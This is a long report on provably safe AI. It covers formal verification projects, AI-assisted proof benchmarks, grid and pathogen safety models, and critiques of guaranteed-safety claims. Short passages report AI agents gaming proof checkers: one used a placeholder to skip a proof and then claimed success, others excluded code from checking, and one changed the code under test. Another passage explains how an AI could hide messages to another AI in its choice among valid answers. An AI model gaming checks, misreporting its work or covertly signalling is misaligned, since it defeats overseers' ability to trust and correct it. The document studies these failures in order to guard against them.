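In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for AGI that provably satisfies requirements set by people. They said this would "soon be technically feasible" and was the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, Tegmark (2023) explained that "provable" meant the laws of physics would rule the harm out. The probability bounds of ARIA and LawZero are a much weaker guarantee.

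The plan relied on AI to automate formal verification and mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what algorithm a trained network has learned. In a job advertisement, the Beneficial AI Foundation describes combining the two by deploying AI-written, verified code that contains what the network learned, instead of the network itself. In the grid example, the network might have learned to hold back the output of the largest generator plus the worst demand error. An AI could write this rule in a few lines of ordinary code and prove that the result is always 140 MW. Nobody would have to divide up the network's inputs and calculate bounds for them. The method is attractive when the learned rule is simple, but it's much less clear that anyone could turn the knowledge in a large language model into code that people can specify.

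Omohundro also wanted provable protections for the hardware that AI runs on, so that people could limit an AI's use of computing power and its ability to copy itself. In an online comment, he said he expected AI systems to soon produce software with safety proofs "rapidly and cheaply".

The prediction about proofs has held up well. In 2024 Tegmark's group tested whether AI could supply the hints that verification software needs to check a program. The best model succeeded on 68% of more than 750 programs, according to FQxI's *Open-Source Tool Using AI to Check Code from Max Tegmark and colleagues* (2024). The following year Tegmark reported a figure of 96% in another talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025). That year AI could also write programs together with their proofs in 27% to 82% of cases, depending on the language. Google DeepMind's proofs about Signal followed in November 2026.

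### The Beneficial AI Foundation's projects

By November 2025 Tegmark and the Foundation were also working on Signal, which Tegmark wanted to make the first formally verified messaging app. They were building a framework for dividing up the work, which Tegmark compared to the "blueprints" mathematicians use. A blueprint splits a long proof into many small, linked statements, so that different people or AI agents can each prove one.

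*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, April 2026) presented "trust pages" for four pieces of software: a cryptography library, a database, a storage log from Microsoft and a file-compression program. It also described how the Foundation was organising the Signal project under the name "Signal Shot".

These projects show how the work has narrowed since 2023. They prove properties of conventional software and don't extract code from a neural network, so they support Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about verification but not their claim about interpretability. They protect some of the software that an AI or a human attacker might target, but they don't make AGI itself safe.

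The encryption code that DeepMind's agents verified is also only part of a messaging app. A verified app needs specifications for tasks such as storing keys, adding devices and restoring backups. The Foundation therefore still has plenty of work to do, and shared tools and standards become more useful as other organisations' AI gets better at proofs.

### The 2024 project list and Atlas Computing

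*Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) started from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that human-level AI was likely by 2027 and would probably lead to superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. These dates were not project deadlines, but if the forecast was right, anything meant to restrain superhuman AI had to be ready within about five years of the discussion in July 2024.

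One of their ideas was simple hardware that enforces agreements, which Tegmark and Omohundro had called "provable contracts". For example, two companies might each be willing to limit the size of their training runs if the other did the same. Suitable chips could block any run above the joint limit, so neither company would have to trust the other. In the comments on the post, Omohundro suggested that such contracts could solve many social dilemmas. A reader who had noticed the dates 2028 and 2029 had instead expected either AI that stays provably safe as it becomes superhuman or social mechanisms that provably keep society safe. A chip that enforces one narrow rule is easier to build than either, and it would be useful sooner.

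Atlas Computing shares a history with Safeguarded AI. Its founder, Evan Miyazono, earlier directed projects at the technology company Protocol Labs that included the Open Agency Architecture proposal, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*. In *Announcing Atlas Computing*, the organisation planned to solve some of the problems of getting the technology into use by the time Dalrymple's programme ended.

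In Atlas's announced design, users write a specification and examine it with conventional software, then a separate AI system proposes solutions with evidence that they meet the specification. By May 2024 Atlas and a partner, Topos, had a roadmap for applying this idea to software, which the talk *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024) describes. The thesis was that formal verification offers the best protection against attacks by people or AI, and that AI could make it cheap enough to use widely. Atlas's focus on protecting software therefore fits the revised version of Safeguarded AI better than the original.

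With support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, Atlas has since begun developing an AI tool that generates, reviews and validates specifications for computer code. Writing specifications is especially awkward because a proof checker can't detect a requirement that someone forgot to include. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input.

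In an undated summary of its work, Atlas Computing says it currently supports the development and adoption of AI-powered verification tools. Product research, including mock-ups and roadmaps, comes next. This suggests the organisation was still looking for users.

### What each effort builds and how much time it assumes

| Effort | What it builds now | Stated timing or assumption about time |
|---|---|---|
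| LawZero | Its own AI, first as a guardrail for other companies' models | Short-term and long-term work in parallel; no dates for the steps on its research page |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Verified software, and open tools for verifying more | Its job advertisement sought people concerned that AGI is "not many decades" away |
| Goldhaber and Omohundro's list | Project proposals, including provable hardware | Superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029, on Aschenbrenner's forecast |
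| Atlas Computing | Tools for specifying and checking code that AI writes | Some technology-transfer problems solved by the end of Dalrymple's programme |
| Safeguarded AI | Tools for other developers' AI, and verified software | Cybersecurity teams finish in November 2027 |

Tegmark and Omohundro's approach assumes that AI will become good at proofs before it becomes too dangerous to control. That assumption has held so far, and faster progress helps the Beneficial AI Foundation and Atlas as long as they keep access to the latest models. They are short of people who can decide what the software should do.

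LawZero's position is harder because, although its researchers can use better AI to write code and run experiments, the models they want to guard improve at the same time. If the most aggressive forecasts are right, LawZero has perhaps a year to turn a theorem with two unmeasured quantities into a guardrail that companies will install. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the new funding could give LawZero time to test those quantities and train a competitive model. The case for taking the risk of finishing too late is that Scientist AI might be able to judge whether an AI's advice will hurt someone, which verified software can't do.

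## How much has AI shortened the work of proving systems correct?

ARIA's new plan relies on general AI models to find proofs, so it matters how much of that work they can already do. In the best-documented cases, AI has cut the human labour of proving conventional software correct by a factor of ten or more. There is much less evidence that it saves labour for neural networks that control physical equipment.

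### What a proof cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls access to the hardware). According to ARIA's cybersecurity call, verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. That is about 340 lines per person-year, or fewer than two per working day.

Some figures for seL4 are lower because people count different parts of the work. The seL4 team reported in a 2009 paper that the proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into general tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The 11 person-years specific to seL4 imply about 850 lines per person-year. ARIA doesn't break down its figure of 27 person-years, which may include writing the kernel or proving further properties later.

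CompCert is a compiler that translates C code into machine code, with a proof that the translation doesn't change what the code does. It took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, or nearly 17,000 lines per person-year. This rate looks much faster than seL4's only because it counts lines of proof instead of lines of program. *PROMISE* (2026) gives both counts for another verified kernel, CertiKOS, which has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code. At CompCert's pace, a proof of that length would take 12 person-years, which again means fewer than 600 lines of code per person-year.

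DARPA, the US military's research agency, put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles through its HACMS programme, which ran for about four and a half years from 2012. Quanta Magazine described a 2015 test in which attackers who started with access to part of a helicopter's computer system had six weeks to take over the rest and failed. There is no comparable rate per line for HACMS, because its teams verified selected components rather than whole vehicles.

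### How AI writes a verified program

AI systems now produce verified programs in a loop:

1. A person writes a specification in a formal language, or reviews one that an AI has drafted.
2. The AI writes a program and a draft proof that it meets the specification.
3. A script looks for forbidden shortcuts, and a proof checker tests each step of the proof.
4. If either finds a problem, the AI reads the error message and revises the program, the proof or both.
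5. The loop ends when everything passes or the budget runs out.

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of lean-zip, a file-compression program written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Its central requirement fits on one line. For every file *x*,

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

If a draft proof forgot the empty file, say, the checker would report the missing case and the AI would add it.

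This loop also suits training, because a checker is hard to game and can mark thousands of attempts without human help. Its error messages usually identify the step that failed, so the AI learns more from them than from being told only that the proof is wrong.

Models sometimes bypass the proof checker instead of proving the code correct. Most proof languages have a placeholder command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof, so that people can work on something else first. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that used such a command when it couldn't prove part of an encryption program, then reported success. After Philipp banned the command, agents began to exclude pieces of code from checking. Developers can block many of these tricks by locking the specification and listing every unproved assumption.

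A more serious possibility is a bug in the checker itself. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding vulnerabilities, including in the checker. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, so a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in each of them to pass. Claude wrote one of the four and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision from a human expert. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that checker, but not in the compiler used to build it.

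None of this helps if the specification leaves out a requirement, as in the earlier example of a sorting program that always returns an empty list. In Philipp's project, an agent put two fields in the wrong order when deriving the keys for an SSH connection. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order, and the mistake was discovered only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with a standard SSH server.

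### From short functions to whole repositories

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often the loop succeeds. "Vericoding" is their name for generating verified code from a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding" from a description in ordinary language. They collected 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used AI to translate many between three languages. They removed any existing programs and proofs, then asked nine off-the-shelf models to write both. For most tasks, each model had five attempts.

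| Language | Tasks solved by at least one of the nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

Dafny and Verus use an automatic solver for much of the logic, so the AI mainly has to supply hints. In Lean, the AI has to write more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that the Lean in the models' training data was mostly mathematics, with little verified code.

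The left-hand column, which ARIA quotes in its call, combines the results of several models, so it overstates what one model could do. It also covers only about 6,900 tasks, because Bursuc and colleagues discarded faulty ones and separately reported about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. In a sample of successful solutions they inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been badly translated. The 96% that Tegmark reported for an easier task, adding hints to existing Dafny programs, is also a combined score; the best single model reached 89%.

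Most of these tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) set a harder test, using 43 collections of linked files based on real software. An agent has 90 minutes to write the missing code and prove that it meets every specification. GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with eight, but was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

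GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the individual specifications. The average collection has 63, so if failures had been independent, it would have completed fewer than one in a thousand collections of that size. But its failures were concentrated in specifications that tended to depend on the same few missing invariants, conditions that remain true whatever the program does. An agent can prove many specifications once it finds the right invariant, but without it can waste the whole 90 minutes on separate attempts.

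Newer models would probably score higher. Special-purpose proof systems may also be unnecessary, since *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do better than purpose-built ones. This supports ARIA's decision to stop paying for a specialised model, at least for software.

### Real programs verified in 2026

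The largest project by length of proof is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the length of the proofs as 180 million lines. Google DeepMind's work on Signal runs to more than three million lines, according to Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026).

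The most informative account is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), in which the two MIT professors used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report, so the two projects aren't entirely independent evidence.

| Project | What the proofs cover | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | Security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries | 180 million lines of proof |
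| Google DeepMind | Signal's core cryptographic protections, down to machine instructions | Over 3 million lines of proof |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel and several programs that run on it | 1.6 million lines of proof; the kernel has 6,657 lines of code |
| Philipp | Encryption, secure connections and a messaging client | 77,700 lines of code; 49,280 separate facts to prove |

Philipp directly compared the human effort in one case. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and verify a comparable version of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme. With AI agents, the same job took about six hours of supervision, a 40-fold saving, or about 20-fold after allowing for review and for building up the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. The proof is also modest, because it rules out run-time errors such as overflows but doesn't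 show that the program encrypts correctly. The same is true of most of the collection.

Verifying xv6 took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, half of them 13 words or shorter. They don't give their hours, but if both had worked on nothing else for the 102 days, they would have spent 0.56 person-years and verified about 11,900 lines of code per person-year. That is 35 times the rate for seL4 using ARIA's figure, or 14 times if only the work specific to seL4 counts. Both ratios are rough because the two kernels' proofs establish different things.

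Proof length is no longer a useful measure of effort. The xv6 development has 240 lines of proof per line of kernel code, compared with about 29 for CertiKOS. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich later had an agent translate everything into Lean, the proof shrank by about half.

In that translation, an agent moved more than a million lines of proof to another language with far less supervision than the original work needed. ARIA's old schedule made almost everything wait for a new modelling language, but a team could now reasonably begin its proofs in an existing language and move them later. Updating a proof when the program changes also now takes little work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the xv6 proof for a new version of the program 26 times, and a typical update took two prompts and 35 minutes of the agent's time.

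Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that finding proofs is no longer the bottleneck in many problems. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error. In mathematics, though, people have often agreed on the exact statement to prove long before anyone finds a proof, and software seldom comes with an agreed statement. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has made proofs less work to produce but has not, by itself, reduced the work needed to trust them.

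### Does this carry over to large concurrent software?

Concurrent software does several things at once, so its behaviour depends on the order in which they happen. If two processor cores each carry out ten steps, there are 184,756 possible orders. With three cores, there are more than five trillion. The software that runs a power grid is heavily concurrent, but the benchmarks mostly avoid concurrency. Ye and colleagues list concurrent protocols as the main kind of program missing from their benchmark.

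Xv6 is therefore an important case. Kaashoek and Zeldovich model hardware with eight cores, interrupts, disk transfers and power failures at any moment. They handle the many possible orders of these events with concurrent separation logic, a method that gives each piece of memory an owner. A core may use only the memory it owns, and it gains or gives up ownership by taking or releasing a lock. The proof can then follow one core at a time, because no other core can interfere with that core's memory.

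Agents wrote individual proofs well once somebody had decided who owned what, but they were poor at making those decisions and at choosing abstractions. While verifying the file system, they reasoned about the raw contents of disk blocks until the specifications became unmanageable, and the professors had to make them introduce concepts such as "file" and "directory". Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, so the professors discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. In three cases they needed three attempts.

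One such failure came from a real bug. When a process deleted a file, xv6 marked the file's record as free slightly too early. Another process could then reuse the record, and under the right conditions the disk space would be lost until the next restart. An agent trying to prove this code correct missed the bug. On one attempt it changed the operating system's code, and on another it added an unproved assumption, which an automatic report of assumptions exposed. The professors eventually found and fixed the bug.

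The main theorem limits which outputs xv6 may produce but doesn't require it to produce any, so a kernel that froze would satisfy it. A grid controller that froze could cause a blackout. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that every process keeps making progress, or that one process can't read another's secrets.

Ammann warned in a May 2026 thesis that proving that complex concurrent software preserves its invariants in every possible order of execution might not be tractable. Four months later, two experts had done it for xv6, a small kernel. Linux has tens of millions of lines, thousands of times as many as xv6, and nobody knows whether the method will work at that scale. *PROMISE* had found in April that AI's performance fell sharply on large proofs with many interdependent parts. The xv6 project kept its parts separate by putting each function's specification in one file and its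 proof in another, but experts had to design that structure.

Checking the complete xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. At that rate, a million lines of similar code would take more than eight days. Checking time grows as AI writes more proofs, and ARIA's planned database would reduce it by rechecking only what a change affects.

### Neural networks that control physical systems

None of the four projects in the table proves anything about a neural network that controls physical equipment. The original plan for Safeguarded AI depended on such proofs, which are hard for a different reason.

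Programmers write conventional code in meaningful pieces that a proof can follow. A trained network has no such pieces, so the proof has to cover its inputs region by region, as in the grid example. Dividing each of that controller's three inputs into 100 slices gives a million regions to check. Ten inputs would give 10^20, and a real grid has far more than ten. Good software divides the space more cleverly, but the general problem is NP-complete even for simple kinds of network, which means no known method is fast in every case. An AI that excels at mathematics can write better verification software, but the calculation may still be too large.

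Ammann's thesis makes the same warning about a network that keeps a power grid stable as it does about concurrent software, and suggests neural certificates as a way round the problem. One kind it lists, a supermartingale, works much like a Lyapunov function but bounds a probability, such as that of a blackout. It is a function *V* that gives each state *s* of the grid a number, under three conditions:

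- *V*(*s*) is never negative.
- *V*(*s*) is at least 1 if *s* is a blackout.
- From any other state, the average value of *V* one step later is no higher than *V*(*s*), even for the worst demand that the model allows.

It follows that

P(a blackout ever occurs, starting from *s*) ≤ *V*(*s*).

*V* cannot rise on average, so the chance that it climbs from 1/20,000 to 1 is at most 1 in 20,000. A certificate would therefore meet the grid's specification if its value were below 1/10,000 in every permitted starting state.

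As with a Lyapunov function, a second neural network can supply *V*, but someone must still check that the conditions hold in every state. The third condition is the hardest to check because it involves both networks and the physics of the grid. For a large grid, even this check could require too much computation.

AI has probably helped the plan's proof work least where the system to be verified is a neural network. It may be better to avoid the problem by replacing the network with ordinary code, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggested, but nobody has shown that this would work for a national grid without losing the performance that made the network attractive.

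### How much of the 2024 plan's proof work can AI do?

The table gives a rough estimate for a controller like the one in the grid example. It leaves out writing world models and specifications, which is a separate job. The second column is a guess at how the human effort would have been divided without AI, and the third is a guess at how much of each part AI can now take over.

| Part of the proof work | Share of human effort without AI | Share AI can now do | Evidence |
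|---|---|---|---|
| The proof checker and its supporting software | 10% | 80% | Claude's checker for Lean, written under heavy supervision |
| The risk bound that follows from the world model | 15% | 90% | Machine-checked mathematics |
| Conventional software, such as the monitor and the backup controller | 35% | 90% | Xv6 and Philipp's collection |
| The neural network's behaviour on every input | 40% | 20% | Very little; mostly a guess |

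If AI cut the work on conventional software by a factor of 14 to 35, it would be doing 93% to 97% of that work. The table uses 90% because few teams have experts as good as Kaashoek and Zeldovich.

Multiplying the shares and adding the results (8% + 13.5% + 31.5% + 8%) shows that AI can do about 61% of the work. This figure depends heavily on the network's share of the effort. If that share is 20%, AI can do about 75% of the work, and if it is 60%, AI can do about 47%.

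If AI completes 61% of the work, human effort falls by a factor of about 2.6, far less than the reduction for software alone. Completing that share still doesn't certify the controller, because certification requires a bound on the network, however good the other proofs are.

ARIA's revised programme mostly avoids this obstacle because its first targets are conventional software and hardware. Without the network, the same figures imply that AI can do about 88% of the proof work, which would cut human effort by a factor of eight to nine.

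## Which steps does AI not speed up?

A faster prover shortens only the work that comes after somebody has written down what to prove. Before that, a project needs a language to write in, a model that matches the world and a specification of what people want. AI is useful for drafting all three but much less useful for checking whether the drafts are right, which takes measurements, expert attention and sometimes a regulator's decision.

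### One language for four kinds of behaviour

Even the small imaginary grid mixes four kinds of behaviour. Whether a generator is running is discrete. The charge in a battery changes continuously. Generators fail at random, with known probabilities. Demand may lie anywhere within 40 MW of the forecast, but no one has assigned probabilities to the values in that range.

Engineers already have a good language for most of these: differential equations for continuous change, Markov processes for chance, and hybrid automata for machines that switch between modes. Ammann's thesis argues that building the programme's tools around any one of them would limit their uses. The theorists are looking for a common foundation on which experts can define such languages and connect models written in them. A grid engineer could then join an equation for voltage to a probabilistic model of generator failures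 and prove properties of the combined model.

Much of the difficulty comes from combining unquantified uncertainty with chance. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit the northern or the southern power line, and a repair crew has switched one of them off, but the model gives no probabilities for which one. A blackout occurs if the storm hits the line still in use. If the crew chose before the storm, the chance of a blackout is 50% whichever line it picked, but if it may choose afterwards, the worst case is 100%. The language has to make clear which case applies, and connecting the model to another must not change that.

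Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by reporting the worst case in its set 𝒫 of probability distributions:

worst-case P(blackout) = max over all *p* in 𝒫 of *p*(blackout).

If the crew chose first, 𝒫 contains one distribution for each choice, and both give 50%.

In 2023 Kolly and Segerie listed some of the unsolved mathematics. One problem was to find a single mathematical setting that supports both probability and calculus, which describes rates of change. Another was to extend results about random processes that move in steps to those that run continuously. They knew of nobody who had run an infra-Bayesian simulation, and Kosoy had told them that only three people fully understood the theory. This is a serious handicap because grid engineers and epidemiologists are supposed to read this language.

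Three years later, Ammann's thesis still called the mathematical foundation a bet. The planned definition includes a library of results on when proofs about the parts of a system add up to a proof about the whole. An April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers, listed in the thesis's further reading, covers one such case, Lyapunov functions. It uses "assume-guarantee" reasoning. For example, an engineer might prove that a battery settles down as long as the voltage stays within limits, and separately that the voltage stays within limits as long as the battery settles down. Together, the two proofs look circular, so somebody has to work out when combining them is valid. When it is, engineers can certify a large grid piece by piece.

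AI should speed up much of this work, since it is now good at determining whether a mathematical structure has a certain property. It should speed up the choice of definitions less. A consistent definition can still be hopeless for a grid engineer to use, and in the xv6 project, agents were weak at this kind of choice. People learn which definitions are usable by trying the language on real problems and changing it. Still, teams can begin in existing languages and translate later, so the missing language is probably the easiest obstacle to work around.

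### Validating a model of a power grid

AI can draft a grid model from manuals and textbooks, but it can't determine how often a particular generator fails without records of its failures. The proof about the imaginary grid assumed that each generator has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing within an hour. If the true chance is half that, about 14,000 generator-hours of records would, more often than not, be enough to confirm the limit with 95% confidence. Ten generators would take two months to produce those records, but an operator who already had good logs could do the check in an afternoon.

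The assumption that generators fail independently is much harder to check. It gives a chance of at most 45 in a million that two or more fail in the same hour. To confirm that figure directly, the operator would need about 67,000 hours (more than seven and a half years) without a double failure. Pooling the records of 20 similar grids would cut this to less than five months. But pooled records can't include a kind of failure that no grid has had yet, such as a blackout from overvoltage before April 2025.

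An operator could validate the routine parts of a grid model in months, but would have to rely on engineering judgement for the rest. That is tolerable because engineers understand the physics, sensors are already in place, and small failures happen often enough to be counted.

The model also doesn't need every detail. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. This was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. But no proof limited the error in the approximation, and only games with a real ball could show that three springs were enough.

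Somebody also has to read the model, and Dalrymple's original plan had people checking it line by line. Suppose AI drafts a 100,000-line model of a national grid in a week. An expert who checks 100 lines an hour, six hours a day, needs 167 working days, or about eight months. Ten experts would need just over three weeks if the model divided cleanly between them, but few countries can spare ten such experts, and mistakes tend to occur where one person's part meets another's.

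Ammann's planned reviewing tools could help, but in her reply to critics she rejects fully automated modelling because a mistaken or scheming AI could slip errors into the model. The audit is therefore slow partly by design. If people trusted AI enough to skip the audit, they would have much less need for the proof.

### Why a pathogen is harder than a grid

In a 2024 critique of provable safety on the forum LessWrong, Andrew Dickson used a machine that makes DNA to order as one of his main examples. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested proving that the risk of such a machine producing something harmful stays below a cautious limit. Dickson argued that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over years. In 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, while a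 human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replies that a safety proof can address an easier question, whether a virus can enter a human cell, because it must do so to infect somebody. A cautious model could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. This requires modelling only a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 surface proteins, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

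This is a good answer to the claim that everything must be simulated, but a much weaker answer to the claim that nobody can build a trustworthy model. Some viruses, including HIV, use two human proteins to enter a cell, so checking one pair at a time might miss a dangerous combination. A toxin can kill without infecting anyone, and a virus that destroys crops doesn't need to enter a human cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher who turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the DNA proposal asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". His reason is that biologists still don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. That reason is harder to dismiss than the figure, which is surely too high if AI takes over much of the research.

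Testing such a model is harder than writing it. A grid operator learns from frequent small failures, but nobody can release new viruses to check a model's prediction that they are harmless. Researchers can use cell cultures and animals instead, but each round takes days or months however quickly AI designs the experiment, and the results may not carry over to people. Researchers may never be able to test the model adequately on the most dangerous cases.

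Omohundro, commenting under Ammann's reply, avoids the biology. In his version, a biosafety board approves a list of safe sequences, and the proof shows only that the machine can't make anything else. That is a problem of software and tamper-proof hardware, where proofs are most practical. But the board must judge every new sequence, so a laboratory with an urgent vaccine design would have to wait for its decision.

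### From what people want to what they write

A specification can sound sensible and still permit a disaster. Suppose a grid operator asks for a program that obeys this rule: *demand never exceeds supply for longer than one second*. The rule is meant to prevent blackouts. An AI might offer the following program:

```
if demand > supply:
    disconnect(all_customers)
```

A program that disconnects every customer is easy to prove correct if the switches work within a second, because a grid with no customers has no demand. But it also causes the blackout the operator wanted to avoid.

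The operator can't forbid all disconnections, because grids sometimes have to cut off some customers to save the rest. A better rule would allow the program to disconnect no more customers than necessary, but it could still disconnect a hospital before a car park. Adding protection for hospitals might leave the same poor district without power every time. Each change to the rule requires deciding who should bear the loss, and an engineer may have no authority to decide that.

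Researchers call turning an informal wish into a formal rule "intent formalization". Lahiri describes it as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents in a March 2026 paper that Ammann's thesis also lists. It matters more with AI partly because human programmers fill many gaps in a specification without noticing. No competent grid engineer would have written the program above, but an AI that searches for anything the checker accepts might well.

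AI can also help find the gaps. The plan that Kolly and Segerie described includes "elicitors", language models that turn people's wishes into formal statements and look for extreme cases where a design meets every requirement but people are unhappy with it. An elicitor would probably find the two-line program in seconds, but it couldn't settle whether 20 minutes without power in one district is better than a slightly higher risk of a national blackout.

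A specification can be far simpler than the thing it governs. Dalrymple's example is that music won't damage anyone's hearing if the volume stays below 80 decibels, a rule that can be written without understanding music. He was optimistic about finding similar rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, but Kolly and Segerie worried about relying on them for decades.

However, even simple objects can be hard to specify. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would, by the end of 2026, produce a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it can't be picked. The proof would need a definition of picking that covers methods nobody has tried yet. A supporter of provable safety agreed to most of the terms, but later put the chance of such a lock by the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

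Even under a complete specification, an AI may be able to do harm through its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 battery schedules all satisfy the rules, the choice of one can carry 10 bits of hidden information. Over a year of hourly choices, that adds up to about 11 kilobytes, enough for several pages of messages to another AI. Ammann's reply proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, but designers can often create one by adding tie-breaking rules.

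### Dickson's case against strong guarantees

Dickson mainly argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. For example, engineers formally verified the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that the design had no internal bugs, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed. An analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect proofs about the code would have left the other four-fifths.

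Ammann answers that a model can be true without being exact. A claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may hold even if nobody can predict the temperature. In case the model is wrong, she relies on a monitor and a backup controller, as in the grid example, but adds the condition that the advanced controller may operate only while the backup could still return the system to safety. The gatekeeper checks two steps ahead and hands over to the backup if the system might leave the region it can recover from. The proof about the advanced controller then has to cover a few minutes instead of a year.

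In a comment under the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful cautious models of this kind were feasible. He thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. His objection to the word "guarantee" is fair, but the design still makes sense because the proof covers only what happens if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it's wrong. The combination suits a grid whose problems show up in the measurements early enough for the backup to act, but it can't help with a virus that has already left the laboratory.

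Dickson also objected that supporters want failure rates of zero, when engineers can only estimate them. Ammann calls this a false choice, since a proof can establish that a risk is below 1% without showing that it is zero. She is right about ARIA's programme, whose specifications always allowed for some risk. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because in their 2023 paper they promised AI that could not do any harm.

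Another objection is that even a perfect model of physics needs data on the initial state of the world. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one cubic millimetre of a human brain, about a millionth of the whole. Ammann replies that complete data matter only for exact predictions, and that a model can allow for whatever nobody has measured. In the imaginary grid, if the operator knew demand only to within 300 MW instead of 40, the controller would have to hold back 400 MW instead of 140. The proof would still be valid, but the batteries would have much less power to sell. Missing data usually make a guarantee more expensive without making it false, provided somebody knows how wide the margin has to be.

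The two sides nearly agree about the limits of provable safety where people are involved. Dickson argues that most serious threats from AI involve human minds or bodies, and asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot's answer will never mislead. Ammann accepts that provable safety doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

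Hatfield-Dodds's sharpest criticism is of this position. He complains that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the dangers of powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications add up. If power, water and software were all much harder to attack, a hostile AI or a terrorist using one could do less damage. A hostile AI could still deceive people, and Ammann doesn't claim otherwise.

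Dickson's last point is that a buyer may check every line of a proof about a DNA machine and still not know whether the machine on the bench is the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Someone who uses an AI service over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all. Ammann replies by pointing to cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, and to hardware that resists tampering. These would help, but a suspicious government would want to inspect the factory that makes the hardware. More than a year later, Ammann's thesis still listed the problem among those that need further research.

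### Does building the model require dangerous AI?

If world models are the bottleneck, AI might help to write them. But in 2023 Kolly and Segerie argued that Dalrymple's plan would then need dangerous AI to make AI safe. The plan at the time called for a model drawing on about two million scientific papers. They thought any AI able to build it would have to be more capable than one that can publish at a leading machine-learning conference, and that an AI able to publish there could start improving itself.

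They hoped that "almost general" AI would be enough. Such systems would be good assistants without yet being too dangerous, and they would build the model piece by piece while people checked it. Ammann makes a similar case in her reply, comparing the assistants she has in mind to the ones programmers already use and mentioning WorldCoder, a research system that writes code describing how its environment works. Dickson doubted that such assistants would be enough, because experts had put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain mapping without getting close to the models the proofs would need. He saw no reason why AI workers of merely human ability would soon succeed.

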